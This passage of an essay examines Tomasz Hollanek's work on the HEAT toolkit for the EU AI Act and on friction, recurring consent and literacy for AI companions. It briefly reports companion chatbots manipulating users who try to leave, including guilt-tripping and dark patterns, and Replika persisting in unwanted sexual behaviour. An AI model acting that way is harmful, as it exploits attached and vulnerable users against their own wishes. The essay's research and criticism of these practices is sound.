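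The idea comes from Hollanek's earlier work on allocentric, or more-than-human, design. An allocentric designer starts from the fact that living things depend on one another and tries to fit human goals to the needs of other species and the limits of the environment. Hollanek wrote about this kind of design in his silkworm essay for Psyche when he was a PhD student.

The exercise might lead the hiring company to ask why it needs a large AI model to read every CV when a short application form would do. A carbon calculation could prompt the same question and would also give the company a number to argue about. The persona is easier to use at the start, before there is a model to measure, and most designers already know the technique. But the environment can't tell a design team that it has been misunderstood, as an applicant can, so the team will be consulting its own idea of what the environment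 needs. This is far from the full partnership he proposed in the silkworm essay.

### Advisers and test sessions

HEAT began in late 2022, when the research unit of Ammagamma, an Italian AI company, contacted the Cambridge researchers, who were already planning a compliance tool. The two groups met online every week and held two workshops of two days each. The academics wrote most of the content, while Ammagamma built the web application and contributed examples from its own projects.

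They also recruited advisers from law, software development, business, disability justice and critical design. Twelve commented on an outline. The board grew to 23 for the second round, when the advisers examined a working prototype and made 177 comments. The team sorted these into comments within the toolkit's scope, those it could not act on and those for later. The exit door and the questions about labour conditions came from the advisers' feedback.

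The advisers influenced HEAT, but they were mostly professionals. The team did not report a comparable round of consultation with people rejected by hiring or credit systems. Hollanek and colleagues call citizens "the other essential half of the equation" and leave their needs for future work.

In August and September 2024 the team held three sessions with prospective users. The participants were three members of the executive team at a small or medium-sized AI provider, 17 employees of a multinational telecommunications company (including developers, lawyers and data protection officers), and 54 AI ethics practitioners on a master's programme. After a short introduction, each group explored the toolkit and discussed how easy it was to navigate, whether its structure supported repeated work, and who in their organisations might use it.

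Participants found the navigation intuitive and compared it to product management software. They suggested a plugin for using HEAT inside their existing software. Several asked whether completing every task would make them fully compliant, so the team added an introductory section, "What you can expect?", to correct this impression.

These sessions assessed usability. The paper gives no scores and doesn't compare HEAT with an ordinary checklist, and none of the groups took a product through the whole process. People on a master's programme about ethical AI are also likely to be more patient with such a toolkit than engineers with a deadline. The question about full compliance may be the most useful result, because it suggests that some users still saw the toolkit as a checklist, even though it was designed not to be one.

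Hollanek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people were already using the released version and could send feedback through it. They did not identify these users or report any product that had changed as a result. They named testing on real cases as a priority and planned to propose an evaluation at a European Digital Innovation Hub, one of the EU's support centres for companies. In the conference talk *Can the EU AI Act be Feminist?*, HEAT co-author Drage (2025) presents the toolkit as a response to demand from companies. This is some evidence that companies were interested, but it does not show what they did with the toolkit.

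### What the team gave up

The team originally didn't want users to be able to mark tasks as complete, because they might then think of ethics as something they could finish. The industry partners replied that projects have deadlines and limited staff, and the team came to worry that a toolkit with no visible progress would be daunting. The team compromised by showing progress through colour instead of checkmarks and percentages. The choice is thoughtful, but a hurried manager could easily treat a coloured task as finished. The team reports no test of whether the colours led anyone to return to a task.

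A larger compromise is that much of the justice content appears under an optional heading, "Go further". Hollanek and colleagues say openly that HEAT does not force anyone to adopt a pro-justice approach. The managers who open an optional section on disability justice will probably be the ones who already care about it. But a free toolkit cannot compel anyone, and companies could abandon a stricter one. The team also placed some of its most important additions, including the justification for AI and the complaints process, among the ordinary tasks, where managers who only want to complete the paperwork will at least come across them.

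The templates may do more damage. Companies can copy HEAT, remove sections that don't apply to them and fill in standard answers to questions that recur across projects. This makes HEAT easier to fit into a company's routine, but a company could also write one good answer to "Why use AI?" and attach it to every product it makes. Flusser's warning that templates hide old decisions applies here too.

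At the start of the project's second year, the consulting firm Accenture bought Ammagamma, the industry partner, and the team had to ask whether it could still offer HEAT for free. Accenture made the toolkit part of its Responsible AI Platform. The main version remains free, and Accenture's clients can have customised copies on private servers. The firm expects this arrangement to support the toolkit's upkeep.

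Hollanek and colleagues say that the takeover did not become a concern, though two of the paper's six authors work for Accenture. They acknowledge that new leaders could neglect or abandon HEAT if it brought no measurable benefit, and they advise other teams to plan for a takeover before signing an agreement. In 2020, Hollanek had asked whether critique could survive inside companies. Accenture now has a commercial reason to maintain HEAT, but also a reason to avoid questions that would put off its clients.

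### A moving deadline

Companies have not yet had to meet most of the duties the team built HEAT for. These were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

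Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. Under EU law, a system that conforms to an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. Completing HEAT does not create this presumption, so a manager with little time will have good reason to start with the standards once they exist. HEAT's makers will then have to show that it is worth the additional work.

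The delay has not settled the argument over how much the Act should require. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly provide more time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, whereas HEAT's makers think it requires too little.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page on HEAT still describes the team as "creating" the toolkit, although the design paper had announced its release by mid-2025. It is unclear whether the web application is still running or reflects the new dates. The team released the content under a Creative Commons licence, so others could update it if Accenture stopped.

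## Friction, repeated consent and AI literacy in his teaching and public work

The HEAT team wanted product managers to reflect before they built something, and Hollanek wants the same for people who talk to the finished product. On The Good Robot, he said that AI assistants might be "too obedient" and conversations with them "too smooth", and that people who get used to this may start to expect it from each other. He proposes friction, a deliberate interruption that makes people stop and think.

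### Cognitive glitching

Hollanek takes the phrase "cognitive glitching" from Dunne and Raby. Such a glitch makes people notice how things are and what is wrong with the usual way of designing them. He thinks the idea suits chatbots because they can be even more immersive than other technologies.

Suppose a man complains to an AI companion about his sister every evening, and it always agrees with him. A designer could make the app show him once a month that it has taken his side forty times and never taken hers. He would still have his companion, but he would also have a reason to question its judgement.

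*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested something close to Hollanek's worry about expectations. It assigned some people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, for three weeks and others to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. But users who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

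The researchers controlled who chatted but not who humanised the chatbot, so something else may explain that link. They also didn't compare a smooth companion with one that interrupts, a comparison needed to test Hollanek's claim.

Three weeks may also be too short for expectations to change. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research led by Aalto University, covering two years, which found that seeking emotional support from a companion can pull users away from important human relationships. That is worrying, but users might drift away from their friends because a companion is available at 3 a.m. rather than because it agrees with them.

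### Asking for consent again

Hollanek proposes recurring consent, in which users agree to the interaction several times instead of only when they sign up. Someone suggested it at a workshop he organised with his Cambridge colleague Aisha Sobey, apparently the one at Jesus College in August 2024 that the podcast's reading list links to. More than fifty researchers, technologists and healthcare professionals took part, according to the workshop's report, *AI Companions for Health and Mental Wellbeing*.

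The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's announcement, *Social AI*, describes a method called backcasting. Participants would explore bad futures in areas such as eldercare and grief, then imagine good ones and work backwards to the policies that could lead to them, two steps that the deadbot stories don't include.

Eleanor Drage, who co-hosts the podcast and worked on HEAT, told Hollanek about someone who was fed up with repeated consent requests. She said each request makes more work because a careful user has to reread the small print to see what has changed. Hollanek agreed that people click "accept" or "reject" mindlessly, but he blamed the design of the requests. He wants interruptions that take users out of the experience without frustrating them. He said there was "no easy answer", partly because users have very different preferences, and some of those differences come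 from neurodiversity.

Kerry McInerney, the other host, compared the problem to two-factor authentication, which is annoying but makes an account more secure. Recurring consent seems to lack a similar benefit, because a user who agrees for the fifth time to talk to the same chatbot gets nothing in return unless the terms have changed or she has changed her mind.

Hollanek's students also suggested showing users information about the system while it generates a reply. People have to wait anyway, so the message takes no extra time, and Hollanek added that it need not be text. This would be easy to try, but a faster model leaves less time for the message, and a company might prefer to show an advertisement instead.

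The case for repeated consent is stronger when a chatbot does something its user never wanted. *AI-induced sexual harassment*, a 2025 paper on Replika, describes users who struggled to redirect or leave a conversation once the chatbot had started behaving inappropriately. The researchers recommend that users be able to give and withdraw consent throughout. Withdrawing consent would change what the chatbot does next, which would help a woman who wants the flirting to stop far more than seeing the terms of service again.

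### What reminders do

Lawmakers have so far preferred reminders to repeated consent, which neither New York's nor California's law requires. According to Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), New York requires companion platforms to repeat a notice, at least every three hours, that the companion is not a person and "is unable to feel human emotion". California's law, which is also in force, requires regular reminders for minors (Bennett School, *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed*, 2025).

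Such reminders may do little for people who are already attached. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief about companions they knew were artificial. The posts show that knowing a companion is artificial is not enough to prevent these feelings, but they can't show how common the feelings are, because the researchers had searched for posts about attachment and distress. *CompanionSim* (2026) also cites evaluations in which boilerplate disclaimers often had limited effect in real use.

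Celeste Campos-Castillo, whom Higley interviewed, and Linnea Laestadius go further in a 2026 commentary and argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could do harm. Many people confide in chatbots because they think a chatbot won't judge or tease them. A reminder might encourage them to confide more, and sharing intimate details can strengthen attachment. The reminder might also be painful for someone with nobody else to talk to, and the two researchers worry that it could increase the risk of suicide.

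In this opinion paper, the authors infer these dangers from research on relationships and self-disclosure, not from a trial of the New York reminder. They also accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

These are reasons not to repeat what users already know, but they don't rule out other kinds of friction. Campos-Castillo points out that companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that therapists have. A teenager about to type a secret may well not know this, and interrupting her to say so would give her a reason to reconsider.

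### Who would design the interruption

Companies already use friction when it benefits them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded manipulatively when users said goodbye, for instance by making them feel guilty. These tactics significantly increased engagement. In July 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* counted 276 "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, in five of the most popular apps. Companies that manipulate users who try to leave can't be trusted to design consent screens that are easy to refuse.

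Regulators could require particular interruptions, but they would have to decide which users need them. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, found that the harms and benefits people reported varied with the role a companion played. It suggests stricter rules for high-risk roles such as romantic partner. For adults, such rules soon lead to a dispute about paternalism. In *AI Companions*, a report on a Stanford workshop co-organised with Anthropic, Linthicum (2026) describes experts who disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster.

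Hollanek said on the podcast that he was starting a "product policy innovation group" to work on friction. This is probably CAPING, which the AI & Society Institute describes as a cross-sector policy group, chaired by Hollanek, that is advancing guidelines for socially beneficial AI companions. CAPING does not appear to have published any yet.

In June 2026 the engineering association IEEE published a recommended practice for AI that imitates empathy, as the chair of its working group explains in Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*. About 70 people had worked on it over 18 months, according to the Emotional AI Lab. A policy brief from the AIOLIA project, which the Embassy of Good Science summarises, also recommends deliberate friction, including breaks and prompts to reflect. Since the general idea already has plenty of support, CAPING could still contribute usefully by testing specific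 interruptions on users.

### Teaching computer scientists

Hollanek also worked on the consent problem with his students at Cambridge. His teaching follows Agre's "critical technical practice", and he has computer scientists read critical texts directly and discuss them in class. Agre hoped such reading would also make computer scientists reconsider which research goals were worth pursuing.

The aim is epistemic humility, which Hollanek explains as recognising that you will never know some things from your own experience and education, so you have to engage with other people to understand what good design is. A student who has learned to judge a companion app by how long people talk to it might read a sociologist's book on loneliness and realise that a long conversation could be a bad sign. She would still have to ask her app's users to find out whether that was true for them.

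For Hollanek, designers need humility first, and then use participatory methods to bring in people who usually have no say. This order makes sense, because a designer who is sure she knows what users need has no reason to listen to them. But it could also work the other way round, since designers might learn more humility from talking to angry users than from studying theory.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of this teaching. A good one would follow students into their first jobs and look at whom they consulted and what they built, since an essay on Agre, however good, shows only that the student has understood him.

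### Literacy as knowing your rights

Hollanek cares about AI literacy because people from outside the industry also need some preparation before they can take part in design as equals. The term can mean the ability to build AI systems or to use them effectively, but he puts more weight on understanding how they work and what can go wrong. He is wary of how technology companies promote literacy, by making people feel they will otherwise lose their jobs to someone who uses AI.

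He also borrows a distinction between literacy and competence from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Literacy is the fairly passive process of learning how a technology works, while competence involves engaging with it and may lead people to imagine and make a different version. For example, a class that learns how software ranks CVs gains some literacy, while one that writes its own ranking rules and argues about the results builds competence. Hollanek admits that the distinction is partly semantic.

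He then suggests that AI literacy may be more about learning one's rights, including how to seek redress, than about using AI at work. This seems right for the warehouse applicant whose CV the software ranked last, since knowing where to complain might help her and better prompting won't.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires less than Hollanek implies. He described it as making providers ensure that their users develop AI literacy before they start using a technology. The version adopted in 2024 requires providers, and organisations that deploy their systems, to do their best to ensure that their own staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf know enough about AI. The recruiter would therefore get some training, but the applicant and a teenager with a companion app would not. Two months before the podcast came out, the European Commission proposed weakening this requirement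 so that governments would only encourage companies to promote AI literacy.

Researchers can at least test whether people understand rules about AI. For *AI-Voyager* (2026), 24 people tried a tool for exploring AI legislation, using bills from New York and North Carolina. The material included proposed rules for telling people they are talking to a chatbot and obtaining their consent. Participants were told to work out what the law did, why it mattered and how it might affect people, and most then discussed aloud what they had understood. All but one had at least some college education, so they probably found this easier than many of the people Hollanek wants to include would. Someone who can explain a bill may also still not know how to file a complaint.

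### Working with journalists

Journalists can reach far more people than a workshop can. Hollanek praises reporters who have held AI companies to account, including over deadbots, but he worries about those who never chose to cover technology, such as health or education correspondents who now have to write about AI and have little time to study it. The Leverhulme Centre's *Rethinking Desirable AI* page describes a project he leads to help these journalists explain AI's risks and benefits responsibly. His team held several workshops to find out what journalists needed to learn and what was stopping them, then collected tips and resources in the AI & Journalism Toolkit.

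One tip, from Melissa Heikkilä of the *Financial Times*, is to replace "AI" with "computer" and check whether the sentence still makes sense. "AI decided to cut her benefits" might pass unnoticed, but "a computer decided to cut her benefits" sounds like an excuse, and a reporter might look for the official who bought the software. The check takes a few seconds, which suits people on a deadline. It is less useful for testing a company's claim that its chatbot reduces loneliness, because a reporter would need to ask what the company compared the chatbot with.

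Hollanek has criticised other AI ethics toolkits for changing little, and there is no published evidence yet that this one changes what journalists write. Comparing a newsroom's articles from before and after it adopted the toolkit would be a fairly easy test.

The Pulitzer Center, a US organisation that supports journalism, is one of the partners in his literacy projects abroad and lists him as a guest speaker on its website. The AI & Society Institute calls his public projects "participatory and intercultural", which sounds closer to Tang's competence than to a lecture. How well the projects fit that description depends on whether participants could change what the researchers taught, which neither organisation's profile of him discusses.
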